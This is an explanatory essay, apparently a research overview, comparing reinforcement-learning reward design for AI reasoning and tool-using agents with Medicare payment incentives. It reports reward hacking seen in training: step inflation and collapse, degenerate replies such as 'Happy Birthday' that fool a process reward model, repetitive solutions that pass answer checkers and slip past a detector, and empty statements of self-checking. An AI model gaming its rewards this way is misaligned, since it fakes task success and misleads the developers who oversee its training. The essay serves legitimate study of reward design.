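Averaging the step scores removes the incentive to add steps when a solution is flawless, but not when it contains a mistake. If correct steps score 1 and wrong steps score 0, a solution with 99 correct steps and one wrong step would score 0.99. A model that often makes mistakes can therefore raise its reward by splitting its correct work into more steps, without making fewer mistakes.

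The minimum step score is the same for the short and long versions if the scoring is accurate. But if the process reward model wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, a correct three-step solution passes 94% of the time and a correct nine-step one only 83%, so the model being trained can earn more reward by merging steps.

### Step inflation and step collapse

Rahman and colleagues tested several reward rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter math model. One rule weighted the share of steps judged correct at 0.4 and the judge's verdict on the whole solution at 0.6. If the verdict is negative, the flawed solutions in the table earn 0.30 with four steps and 0.36 with ten.

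The model learned to split simple operations into many small steps. Rahman and colleagues show this with a problem about number bases. After 80 training steps, the model reached the correct answer in 19 reasoning steps, and after 270 training steps it took 39. In the longer answer, the model first states that it needs to understand the problem, then uses separate steps to introduce a number, rewrite it and simplify it.

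It also contains a mistake, because the model lists 14 when asked for divisors greater than 16 and then needs two more steps to rule it out. If the judge detected the mistake, it would lower the reward by about 0.010 in a 39-step solution and 0.021 in a 19-step one. Both deductions are tiny compared with the 0.6 for a positive verdict, but group standardization can magnify them when every solution in the group gets the same verdict.

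The two answers are only one example, but the average number of steps also rose during training. Despite the extra steps, this reward produced the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

Their most accurate method, called selective advantage, gives credit only to correct steps in good solutions and blame only to wrong steps in bad ones. It reached 44.0% on three sets of competition problems, compared with 41.1% for the judge's verdict alone. But without a penalty on the number of steps, it led to even more inflation. The judge had trouble with long solutions and marked few of their steps wrong, so few steps received blame.

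Another reward had the opposite effect. It gave each correct step a reward of 1 divided by the number of steps in the solution, and the model put its entire solution into one step. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the division, but nine rewards of 1/9 add up to the same total as one reward of 1, so a single step has an advantage only after standardization.

Suppose a group contains two flawless solutions, one with a single step and one with nine. The mean of the ten step rewards is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.27. The single step has a value of (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.27, or +3, and each of the nine has a value of about −0.33. The method adds each step's value to those of the steps after it, so the first of the nine gets −3. Training strongly favors the one-step version, although the two solutions are equally good and may contain the same words.

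The collapse therefore changes how the model marks the boundaries between steps, but doesn't necessarily make the reasoning shorter. The developer also loses the step-by-step scoring that the process reward model was meant to provide.

### Credit from the worst step

Reinforcement learning usually gives each step credit for its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) identify this sum as the main reason process rewards fail in training. In one of their examples, a nine-step attempt reached a wrong answer. The first three steps only planned the work and scored well, so the first step received +2.54 credit. Training on such attempts makes the planning more likely and the flawed solution less likely, and the model learned to plan without solving anything.

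Their alternative bases credit on the lowest score in the attempt. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that score, and later steps get nothing. They use a smooth approximation of this rule that weights each step by exp(−score/T), with T = 0.1 in their experiments. A step that scores −0.5 then has more than a million times the weight of one that scores 0.9. When they applied a milder version to the failed attempt, all nine steps received negative credit, and the first wrong step received the most.

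With the sum, performance collapsed after 25 training steps. By step 80, the model averaged around 30% on five math benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, the same model reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. On one benchmark, it matched that model's accuracy in about 30% as many training steps.

Those figures come from the best saved version of each model, which matters because using the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Around step 270, the process reward kept rising while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you," "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right and scores each step without information about whether anything follows, so it detected no error in these replies. The same thing happened in every run that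 relied on process rewards alone.

In a third failure, solutions collapsed into a single very long step. The cause was nearly the same as that of the collapse in ScalePRM. One version of the training subtracted an average score once for every step, so a solution with more steps lost more. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by averaging over tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes, instead of over steps.

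Adding a reward for correct answers on 800 of the 8,000 training problems prevented the empty replies and raised the average score to 53.3%. That was 5 points higher than with answer rewards alone, but about nine-tenths of the difference came from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Two other models also did better with the mixed rewards, by 2.7 and 3.8 points.

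The mixture can still fail if the process reward is too strong. Cheng and colleagues doubled that reward for another model, and training collapsed at step 365. The collapse came within five updates of the first long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct. They tried giving such solutions no reward, but the model produced forms of repetition that their detector missed.

Minimum-based credit neither rewards nor penalizes padding a solution with correct steps, because an unnecessary step that scores well leaves the minimum unchanged.

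### Limiting the total and rewarding progress

Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that a model could earn high process rewards by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. They proposed two ways to limit the total process reward and used them alongside a reward for the correct answer.

The first, clipping, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.5, each correct step in the earlier table earns 0 and the wrong step earns −0.5, so the flawed solution earns −0.5 whether it has four steps or ten. But a model can avoid every deduction by writing almost nothing, so training still needs the answer reward to encourage solving the problem.

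The second method subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the first two earn 0.1 each. When training adds up the rewards from any step onward, the later scores cancel and leave only that step's own score. A long solution therefore can't accumulate credit for its early steps. But a trivial step can still score highly, so training may continue to reinforce it.

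Both methods start from a score for correctness, but a correct step can still be unnecessary. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) proposed scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success. A separate model, called a prover, estimates that chance by trying many times to finish the solution from a given point. If the prover succeeds in 60% of attempts starting before a step and 70% of attempts starting after it, the step earns 0.10.

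Suppose each step earns credit equal to the change in the chance of success, which starts at 0.60, rises to 0.90 through correct work and falls to 0.10 after a wrong step. Three correct steps might earn 0.10 each, and nine would earn about 0.033 each. The wrong step earns −0.80 in either case, so both totals are −0.50. A step that only restates the problem earns about zero. Going back and forth between states gains nothing because the changes cancel, as in potential-based shaping.

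Setlur and colleagues reported that adding such credit to the answer reward made reinforcement learning five to six times as sample-efficient and raised accuracy by more than 6%. The choice of prover matters because a useful step doesn't register as progress if the prover can solve the problem from any starting point or always fails.

Estimating the chances by repeated attempts also takes a lot of computation, so developers train a model to predict them. If that model scores each step's progress directly, its errors may not cancel out. A stock phrase wrongly scored at +0.02 would earn +0.20 after ten repetitions. Even with perfect estimates, a useless step earns zero, so the reward doesn't discourage it.

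### Rewards for checking one's own work

Cheng and colleagues note that habits such as backtracking and verification can improve a model's reasoning, so a developer may want to reward them. But a sentence announcing a check looks much the same whether or not the model checked anything.

Hospitals have had this problem with paperwork. Thorough teaching and follow-up when heart failure patients go home can prevent readmissions, but the national measure recorded only whether staff had documented the instructions. Chassin and colleagues warned that hospitals could satisfy it with a well-designed form, and cited research that found no relationship between hospitals' scores and their readmission rates.

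Suppose the same incentive applies to an agent whose first draft is right 80% of the time, and a real check finds and fixes half of the errors. Checking then raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.80 to 0.90. If a correct answer earns 1 and any statement that the work has been checked earns 0.05, a real check earns 0.10 more on average than an empty statement. On easier questions, where the draft is right 99% of the time, that advantage shrinks to 0.005, and the agent can earn ten times as much by adding another empty statement.

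Rewarding only the checks that find an error would let the agent gain credit by making a mistake on purpose and then correcting it. Credit for progress removes that gain. A deliberate mistake that lowers the chance of success by 0.70 loses the agent 0.70 in credit, and correcting it earns the same amount back. An empty check earns nothing, and neither does a real check when the draft was already right. But if a wrong draft would otherwise certainly fail, real checks earn 0.10 on average, which is exactly how much they raise the chance of success. The agent may need many attempts to learn this, since nine in ten real checks change nothing.

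Some researchers have gone further and used a model's own judgment as the entire reward. Rahman and colleagues rewarded solutions that agreed with the majority of the model's 16 attempts. At first this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, but performance collapsed after 150 training steps because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. They found a similar collapse with Intuitor, which rewards a model for being certain and led to confident wrong answers. Agreement and confidence are useful signs of a correct answer only while the model isn't rewarded for them.

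### Rewards for passing tests

Tests that the agent does not write are harder to satisfy with empty statements. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained an agent to carry out software tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. When an attempt ends, a program runs a set of tests that the agent has not seen, and the reward is

number of tests passed ÷ 20

The divisor is the same for every task, although the median task has only four tests. Yang and colleagues based the reward on the number of tests passed rather than the share because they had designed harder tasks to have more tests. Passing 10 of 20 tests earns 0.5 and passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1, whereas a reward based on the share would be the same for both. They gave credit for partial success because many tasks were too hard for the agent to complete, so a reward for complete success alone would usually have been zero.

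A command earns reward only if it passes a new test, so this is not a per-action reward. But an extra command carries no penalty and might pass another test worth 0.05. The agent cannot see the tests, so it has the same reason to keep working as the chemistry agent that could not see its reference list.

Yang and colleagues found that the number of turns grew uncontrollably in experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model. The growth was milder in their main 122-billion-parameter model, where the average rose from 10.4 turns per attempt to about 20.7 and then leveled off after roughly 60 training steps. Meanwhile, the main model's score on a separate benchmark continued to improve, so at least some of the added work was probably useful.

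The finished agent still averaged 94.4 turns per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks, up from 31.5 before reinforcement learning. It solved 64.0% of the tasks, up from 49.4%, which works out to about 430 extra turns for each additional task solved. Its success rate rose from 58% to 78% on medium tasks, but only from 30% to 33% on hard ones. In six tasks that it failed, it used between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used between 6 and 40 turns on the same tasks, though with more generous limits on text and reasoning.

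The reward may not explain all of this growth. Yang and colleagues never trained a matching agent rewarded only for complete success. In another run, 98.3% of the agent's attempts to summarize its earlier work failed, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30 as it repeated tasks it had already finished. Penalizing each step would have lowered the agent's reward for this repetition without restoring its memory.

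## Does rewarding only the outcome remove unnecessary steps?

If rewarding an agent for searching makes it search too much, the obvious remedy is to remove that reward. In the invented search example, a developer would drop the 0.10 bonus and reward only correct answers.

| Searches | Reward with the bonus | Outcome reward only | Success minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
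| 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | **0.80** |
| 3 | 1.22 | **0.92** | 0.77 |
| 4 | **1.32** | **0.92** | 0.72 |

The fourth search no longer adds to the agent's reward, so the agent has no incentive to go on to a fifth or sixth. But three and four searches now tie for the highest reward, and both are worse than two, the efficient number. The agent makes the third search because removing the bonus still leaves the cost of searching out of its reward, and it has no reason to skip the useless fourth. The doctor in the Ellis-McGuire model likewise provides too many services when an insurer reimburses exactly what each one costs.

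### Tool calls on easy and hard questions

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models call a tool they don't need. They gave 16 models GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school math problems. Each model first answered every problem eight times without tools. Problems it got right at least half the time counted as easy for that model, and the rest as hard. The models then tried each problem eight more times with an optional Python interpreter.

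| Models (averages) | Easy: no tool | Easy: tool available | Calls | Hard: no tool | Hard: tool available | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six used through an API | 93.2% | 86.4% | 0.53 | 16.4% | 46.0% | 0.58 |
| Four trained by reinforcement learning to use tools | 93.2% | 89.9% | 1.42 | 18.3% | 29.1% | 1.57 |
| Six other open models | 95.8% | 81.3% | 0.86 | 14.1% | 15.6% | 0.93 |

The models made almost as many calls on easy problems as on hard ones, so they were not limiting the tool to problems where they needed it. In a separate test where no available tool was relevant to the question, the leading models still called one about 20% of the time, and open models about 37%. Newer models have since replaced these, which include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and may be better at choosing when to call a tool.

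Zeng and colleagues also conclude that tools make models less accurate on easy problems, by an average of 3 to 14 percentage points depending on the group of models. The 14-point average comes mostly from two Llama models, which lost 28 and 49 points. The four Qwen models in the same group lost only 2.5 points on average.

#### How much of the fall is real?

Part of this fall is regression to the mean, because the same eight attempts without tools both sorted the problems and served as the baseline. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving a certain kind of problem. In eight attempts, it will get at least four right about 64% of the time, and those problems will go into the easy group with an average score of 61%. Eight new attempts would average 50%, so the score would fall by 11 points even if the tool had no effect. For the same reason, scores in the hard group would rise by 19 points.

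Combining the two groups removes this bias, because sorting the problems can't affect a model's score on the whole test. With each group weighted by its size, Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 85.2% without the tool to 83.0% with it, much less than the 11.5 points it lost on its easy problems. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.5%. Accuracy still fell for 13 of the 15 models whose group sizes Zeng and colleagues report. One of the two exceptions, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored only 36% without tools, far below much smaller models, so its result probably reflects a fault in the scoring.

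The whole-test figures include any real benefit on hard problems, so they probably understate the harm on easy ones. Another experiment in the paper provides a better test because it sorted problems using 1,024 attempts without tools. With that many attempts, a problem's measured success rate is usually within three percentage points of the true rate, so regression to the mean has little effect. Tools still lowered accuracy on problems that Qwen3-8B solved more than about 80% of the time without them. The claim therefore holds for several models, but the effect is smaller than the main table suggests.

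It is less clear that the calls themselves lower the score. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10 calls per easy problem, so at most one attempt in ten included a call. Those calls could explain its 4.3-point loss only if they caused wrong answers in more than 40% of the attempts that included them. The instructions for using the tool, or the format they require, may have interfered even when the model made no call. The setup seems to matter, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored about 88% on GSM8K with the tool in this experiment and 61% in another experiment in the same paper.

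### Training on correct answers alone

The evidence on training is stronger. Zeng and colleagues taught three Qwen2.5 models to imitate worked examples of tool use, then rewarded them only for correct answers to math problems. On competition problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the 7-billion-parameter model went from calling a tool in an average of 2.2 turns per problem to 6.8, out of a maximum of 16.

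Some of those calls were useful, because the trained model solved far more problems. To find out how many calls it needed, Zeng and colleagues continued training with a different reward. The reward for a wrong answer was still −1, but each call now reduced the reward for a correct answer by 0.05. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of calls in brackets.

| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
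|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 60.7% (1.5) | 10.4% (1.4) | 2.9% (1.5) |
| 7B, answer only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7B, answer and efficiency | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32B, before training | 91.4% (1.0) | 23.3% (1.4) | 15.0% (1.4) |
| 32B, answer only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
| 32B, answer and efficiency | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

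Across the three tests, the 7B model's average number of calls fell by 66.7%, from 5.1 to 1.7, while its average accuracy fell from 51.9% to 50.8%. Most of the calls it had learned to make under the outcome reward were therefore unnecessary. The drop on AIME 2024 may be a real loss, but it amounts to ten of 240 attempts. The larger model made about 60% fewer calls with no overall loss of accuracy.

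This does not show that the models could have learned equally well with the deduction from the start. The efficient versions began as copies of models that had already trained with plenty of calls, and some of those calls may have helped them learn.

Outcome-only training doesn't always increase tool use. On the easy GSM8K problems, the 32B model's average number of calls fell from 1.0 to 0.5 as its accuracy rose, while the 7B model's calls increased. A stronger model may do better without the tool, in which case the outcome reward alone is enough to discourage calls.

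Zeng and colleagues think that models also overuse tools because they underestimate what they can do without them. To correct this, they collected pairs of attempts at the same problem, one with at most one tool call and one with many, and trained models to prefer the first. ReTool-32B, which had been trained with outcome rewards, then made 0.5 calls per GSM8K problem instead of 2.5, and its accuracy rose from 87.3% to 94.2%. This is good evidence that many of the calls were unnecessary, but weaker evidence that underestimation caused them, because training on such pairs would teach a model to make fewer calls whether or not it had misjudged its own knowledge.

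### Why some agents stop using their tools

When Kim and colleagues trained an agent to answer questions about photos, rewarding only the outcome, it almost stopped zooming in as its accuracy rose. The same thing happened when they repeated the training on a different set of 6,000 questions. The agent wasn't penalized for long attempts, because they left out any that exceeded the turn limit instead of counting them as failures.

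Both teams trained with DAPO, a variant of the GRPO algorithm, so the algorithm alone can't explain the difference. The result depends on whether attempts with tool calls succeed more often than attempts without them. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a question, four with tool calls and four without, and half of the eight succeed. Each success then has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1.

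| Successes with the tool | Successes without it | Average advantage of attempts with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | +0.5 |
| 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | −0.5 |

We should expect more tool calls when the tool does something the model can't reliably do alone, as Python does for a small model on competition math, and fewer when the model can usually answer directly and the tool adds little or gets in the way. For example, Kim and colleagues' agent could already see the whole photograph, and a close-up rarely answers a question about three-dimensional layout. Habits an agent learns on hard questions can also persist on easy ones, where every attempt succeeds, so the advantages are zero and training on those questions doesn't discourage the habits.

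Outcome rewards can also discourage good tool calls. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines a version of GRPO that gives every turn in an attempt the same credit or blame. Credit and blame balance across all the turns in a group of attempts. But if failed attempts contain more tool-call text per turn than successful ones, tool calls get more blame than credit.

Suppose three of four attempts succeed in two turns each, with 40 tokens of tool-call text per turn. The fourth fails after six turns, with 60 tokens per turn. There are six successful turns and six failed ones, so the advantage is +1 for each successful turn and −1 for each failed one. Tool calls receive 6 × 40 = 240 in credit and 6 × 60 = 360 in blame, a net of −120, even though most attempts succeeded.

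Failed attempts often contain more tool-call text, because models tend to try again when a call returns an error. If the final answer is wrong, a retry that worked is penalized as much as the call that failed. Giving every token equal weight makes this worse, since long failed attempts then count for more than short successful ones. In the paper's experiments, this weighting turned the net credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

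The agent in that study, a 3-billion-parameter model, kept calling its tool about as often as before, but a growing share of the calls failed to run, and its accuracy eventually fell below that of a tool-free reference. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model half that size began to write malformed calls. Training the model on examples of tool use beforehand prevented this. When successful calls fall, then, an agent may have forgotten how to use its tool rather than learned to do without it.

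### Medicare's penalty for readmissions

The largest experiment in paying American hospitals for outcomes is the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program. Congress created it in 2010, and since October 2012 Medicare has penalized hospitals if too many of their patients return within 30 days. The program first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and later added other conditions. The penalty cuts a hospital's base payments for all fee-for-service Medicare admissions by up to 3% (CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*).

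A readmission is an unusual outcome to penalize, because it is also a form of care. A hospital can lower its readmission rate by making patients healthier or by not readmitting patients who need to come back.

Readmissions fell after 2010, but researchers disagree about how much of the fall was real. Medicare compares each hospital's readmissions with the number expected for patients as ill as its own, judging by their recorded diagnoses. In January 2011, shortly after the program was announced, Medicare raised the number of diagnoses a hospital could list on a claim from about 10 to 25, which made patients look sicker in the records. If a hospital has 20 readmissions and its expected number rises from 20 to 22, its performance appears to improve by 9% even though nothing has changed for its patients.

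In *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) recalculated the rates using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. The extra decline after the announcement shrank from 1.04 percentage points a year to 0.54. The remaining decline was no larger than in two comparison groups after they adjusted for different starting rates. They conclude that the program either had no effect or reduced readmissions everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies had found.

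Observation stays are a second problem. A patient under observation may spend the night in the same ward as admitted patients, but Medicare classifies the stay as outpatient care, so it does not count as a readmission. Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, analyzed 8.9 million hospital stays. The readmission rate for the program's three original conditions fell by 1.48 percentage points when they left out observation stays and by 0.66 when they included them. With those stays included, the rate for conditions outside the program fell just as much. Hospitals weren't necessarily trying to escape the penalty, since other Medicare rules also encouraged them to use observation stays.

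If the penalty caused the improvement, hospitals with more Medicare patients should have improved more, because they had more to lose. *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found no such pattern. MedPAC maintains that the program worked. It points out that readmissions fell from 16.7% in 2010 to 15.6% in 2016 even without adjusting for illness, and that hospitals were admitting fewer mild cases, so some of the recorded increase in severity was real. Both arguments are reasonable, but other changes after 2010 could also explain the unadjusted fall. The penalty may have had a modest effect across the whole system, but a large one is unlikely.

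#### Did patients die as a result?

In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018) found that after the penalties began, the death rate within 30 days of discharge rose faster than the earlier trend, by 0.25 percentage points for heart failure and 0.40 for pneumonia. Most of the increase was among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning sick people away.

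But deaths within 45 days of *admission* did not rise significantly for any of the three conditions. Hospitals may have discharged dying patients sooner, for instance to hospice care, so that more deaths occurred after discharge without increasing the total. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization* also found that deaths after discharge were already rising for heart failure and pneumonia before the program, and that the trend did not change when the program was announced or took effect. The evidence doesn't establish that the penalty killed patients, but it is too indirect to rule out some harm.

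### Accountable care organizations

An accountable care organization (ACO) is a group of doctors, and often hospitals, that can keep part of the savings if its patients' total care costs less than a target and the group scores well on quality measures. Unlike the readmissions penalty, this gives providers a reason to avoid any unnecessary service. According to Medical Economics, Medicare's main ACO program covered 10.3 million people in 2024 and saved $2.4 billion relative to its spending targets, which are only estimates of what care would otherwise have cost.

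*Changes in Low-Value Services in Year 1* compared ACOs in the Pioneer program, an early program that began in 2012, with a comparison group of other providers. Without being told which services to cut, the ACOs reduced their use of 31 kinds of low-value service by 1.9% more than the other providers did in the first year, and their spending on those services by 4.5% more. Harvard Medical School compares the 4.5% with a 1.2% fall in total spending, which suggests that doctors cut wasteful care more than other care.

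The reduction was 1.2 services per 100 patients in organizations that had started with more low-value care, compared with 0.2 in the others. Some of that difference may be regression to the mean, because the researchers grouped the organizations by their earlier rates.

Hospitals and surgeons have responded less. *Hospital Participation in Medicare ACOs* (2025) followed 995 hospitals for up to five years after they joined an ACO. Compared with other hospitals, they did not change how often they admitted emergency patients, how long patients stayed or how much each visit cost. Schoenfeld and colleagues cite studies in which ACOs had no detectable effect on procedures to restore blood flow to the heart, the intensity of spinal surgery, or low-value operations such as partial meniscectomy.

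The incentive may be too weak. ACO members usually still collect a fee for each service. Suppose an ACO keeps half of what it saves, and one of its clinics skips the earlier test, which costs the clinic $60 and brings in $100. The clinic gives up $40 of profit and the ACO receives $50. If the clinic keeps the whole $50, it gains $10 overall, but if it splits the money equally with four partners, it gets $10 and loses $30 overall. Fewer than one in five hospitals in the 2025 study had a contract that made them share losses as well as savings.

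### What makes outcomes hard to reward

A single outcome depends partly on chance. If a hospital treats 100 heart failure patients, each with a 20% risk of returning within 30 days, it will have 25 or more readmissions about one time in eight, even if its care never changes. Medicare reduces this noise by using three years of data, and MedPAC has proposed counting readmissions for all conditions together.

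Agents can also succeed by guessing. On a question with four options, an agent that ignores the evidence is right a quarter of the time, and each lucky success reinforces whatever it did on that attempt. Developers can average over many more cases than a hospital can, so training should eventually favor careful work if it succeeds clearly more often. The signal is much weaker for steps that help only a little. The third search in the example changes the result in one attempt out of 50, so a group of eight attempts usually won't show whether it was worth making.

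Even an accurately measured outcome may not show who or what caused it. A patient may return to the hospital because of poor care on the ward, a missed appointment with another doctor or a lack of help at home. Many accountable care organizations (ACOs) learn only afterward which patients were assigned to them. Similarly, training an AI agent on outcomes alone can penalize a successful tool call for a later mistake.

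Developers can run the same case again to check whether using a tool helped. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* compares the average reward of attempts that used a tool with that of attempts that answered the same question directly, and applies the difference only to the words that begin a call or an answer. Together with two other changes, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six reasoning tests by 3.6 points. But if both kinds of attempt succeed equally often, the difference is zero and the method doesn't discourage needless calls.

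Hospitals also need risk adjustment, since some treat sicker patients than others, and diagnoses on claims capture illness imperfectly. Healthier people tend to join private Medicare Advantage plans, whose members the penalty calculation leaves out. Where those plans are popular, the patients who remain are sicker than their records suggest. *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration* (Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman, 2026) estimates that correcting for this would shift $284 million to $297 million in penalties between hospitals each year, more than half of the total. The estimate assumes that the popularity of these plans reflects hidden illness and not worse hospital care.

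GRPO largely avoids this problem because it compares attempts at the same question. The agent also can't make its question look harder, as a hospital can make its cases look harder by recording more diagnoses. But it can exploit the program that checks its answer. Cheng and colleagues' checker accepted long, repetitive solutions as correct, much as Medicare's formula counted longer lists of diagnoses as evidence of better care.

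If risk adjustment is poor, a hospital can also improve its results by avoiding patients who are likely to do badly. An agent usually can't choose its questions, but its developer can. The version of DAPO that Zeng and colleagues used discards questions the agent always gets right or always gets wrong. This loses nothing under an outcome reward, but a developer who wants to penalize each step needs to keep the questions the agent always gets right, because attempts at those questions differ only in how many steps they took.

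## Does a fixed payment or a price on each step work better?

In the invented search example, the outcome reward gave the agent no reason to skip a useless search. A bundled payment, however, gives a hospital a reason to skip a useless test, because the hospital pays for the test out of the fixed sum it receives for the episode of care. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is a reward for success minus a step price for each tool call.

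A fixed payment and a price on each step both reduce activity. Medicare's fixed, bundled payment for joint replacements lowered spending by about 3% with no measurable increase in complications. Putting a price on each step has cut agents' tool calls by half or more, often with little loss of accuracy. But agents can respond much more strongly than hospitals, and some have stopped using their tools entirely.

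### Why an agent's reward must depend on success

A hospital that receives a fixed payment still has other reasons to treat its patients well, such as its reputation and its doctors' concern for them, but an agent in training has only its reward. The table compares a fixed reward, which the agent receives whatever it answers, with a reward for correct answers only.

| Searches | Chance of a correct answer | Fixed reward of 1, step price 0.05 | Reward for success, step price 0.05 | Reward for success, step price 0.35 |
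|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | **1.00** | 0.50 | **0.50** |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.80** | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.77 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.48 |

With the fixed reward, searching only loses money, so the agent does best by answering at once, whether or not the answer is right. If only correct answers earn the reward, the agent searches twice at a price of 0.05, which is the efficient number. A price of 0.35 is more than the 0.30 that the first search adds, so the agent never searches and is right half the time.

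The price does not have to be exact. Any price between 0.02 and 0.10 leads to two searches, and any price between 0.10 and 0.30 leads to one. A developer who sets the price at 0.09 when a search really costs 0.05 therefore loses nothing in this example.

Group standardization makes the price on each step harder to control, because it can magnify a tiny price just as it magnifies a tiny bonus. On questions that the agent always gets right, the pressure to make fewer calls is the same whether the price is 0.05 or 0.0005. That pressure does little harm on those questions, but the agent may also start making fewer calls on questions where it needs them.

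### Payment per diagnosis and the dialysis bundle

In 1983 Medicare stopped reimbursing hospitals for their costs and began paying a fixed sum per admission, set mainly by diagnosis. Katherine Kahn and colleagues at the research institute RAND compared 14,012 Medicare patients who entered hospital with one of five conditions in 1981–82 or 1985–86. Stays became 24% shorter. Adjusted for how ill the patients were, deaths within 30 days of admission fell from 16.5% to 15.4%, and deaths within 180 days hardly changed.

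Worryingly, the same project found that 15% of patients who went home were in an unstable condition when they left, up from 10%. The study had no comparison group, so better medicine may have hidden some harm from early discharge. Still, time in hospital fell by a quarter without a visible rise in deaths, which suggests that many of those days had been unnecessary.

Medicare extended the idea to dialysis in 2011. Clinics had billed separately for injected drugs, including expensive ones for anemia, so they could earn more by giving larger doses. The new payment for each treatment included the drugs, so each dose became an expense for the clinic. GAO reported in 2012 that clinics used about 23% less of the dialysis drugs in 2011 than in 2007, the year Medicare had based the payment on.

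The bundle and safety concerns both contributed to the change. High doses of the anemia drugs had been linked to strokes and heart problems, and in June 2011 the US drug regulator recommended more cautious dosing. Blood transfusions, which the drugs help patients avoid, became somewhat more common, so some patients may have received too little of the drugs.

### The joint-replacement trial

The best evidence comes from a program for hip and knee replacements that began in April 2016, because Medicare chose the participating areas at random. *Hospital Characteristics Associated With Heterogeneity in Institutional Postacute Care Spending Reductions* describes it as Medicare's first mandatory bundled payment model, and most hospitals in the chosen areas had to take part.

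An episode ran from the operation until 90 days after the patient left the hospital. Medicare continued to pay everyone involved as usual, then compared average spending per episode with a target price at the end of the year. If the target was $25,000 and a hospital's episodes averaged $24,000, the hospital received $1,000 per episode, provided it met a minimum quality standard. A hospital could therefore gain by sending fewer patients to a nursing facility, even though the facility would have collected the fee.

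*Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment Program for Lower Extremity Joint Replacement* (Finkelstein, Ji and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 131,285 operations from the first year of Medicare's bundled payment program. Medicare had assigned 75 areas to the program and 121 to the control group, but later removed eight of the 75. The researchers used the original assignment to correct for the removals.

| First year, per operation | Control areas | Difference under the bundle |
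|---|---|---|
| Patients sent to a nursing, rehabilitation or long-term care facility | 33.7% | −2.9 percentage points |
| Medicare spending on those facilities | $3,871 | −$307 |
| All Medicare spending | $22,872 | −$453 (not statistically significant) |

The incentive was still weak at this stage, because hospitals could earn a bonus of up to 5% of the target price but could not lose money. J-PAL's *The Effects of a Nationwide Medicare Bundled Payment Reform Program* reports no net savings after the bonuses, so Medicare may not have gained.

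The effect grew over time. Through September 2017, spending on hospitals and other facilities fell by $812 (about 3%) more per operation in the chosen areas than in the control areas, not counting bonuses and penalties. Nearly all of this difference came from fewer and shorter stays in nursing and rehabilitation facilities. Complications and deaths did not change measurably, and readmissions fell slightly. These measures would not detect more pain or less mobility in a patient who went home too early.

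Spending on the operation and hospital stay barely changed. Medicare had paid a fixed sum for the stay since 1983, so hospitals were already under pressure to shorten it. The new bundle had the most effect on the care that Medicare had previously paid for separately.

### Volunteers, medical conditions and TEAM

Reported savings are often larger for voluntary bundles. In 1984 the surgeon Denton Cooley began charging an average of $13,800 for heart bypass operations, when Medicare's average payment was over $24,000, according to *Using decision trees to determine participation in bundled payments in sepsis cases*. *Association of Physician Group Practice Participation in Bundled Payments* (Joynt Maddox, Orav and colleagues, 2021) compared 91 orthopedic practices that joined a later Medicare program with 169 similar practices. Payments per joint replacement fell from $18,257 to $15,320 among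 those that joined and from $17,927 to $16,170 among the others, so they fell by $1,180 more among those that joined.

Practices that expect to save money have more reason to volunteer, so the randomized trial is a better guide to what a bundle would do elsewhere. Participants in the voluntary program that began in 2012 could also choose among 48 types of episode, so a hospital could join only for conditions where the target looked generous.

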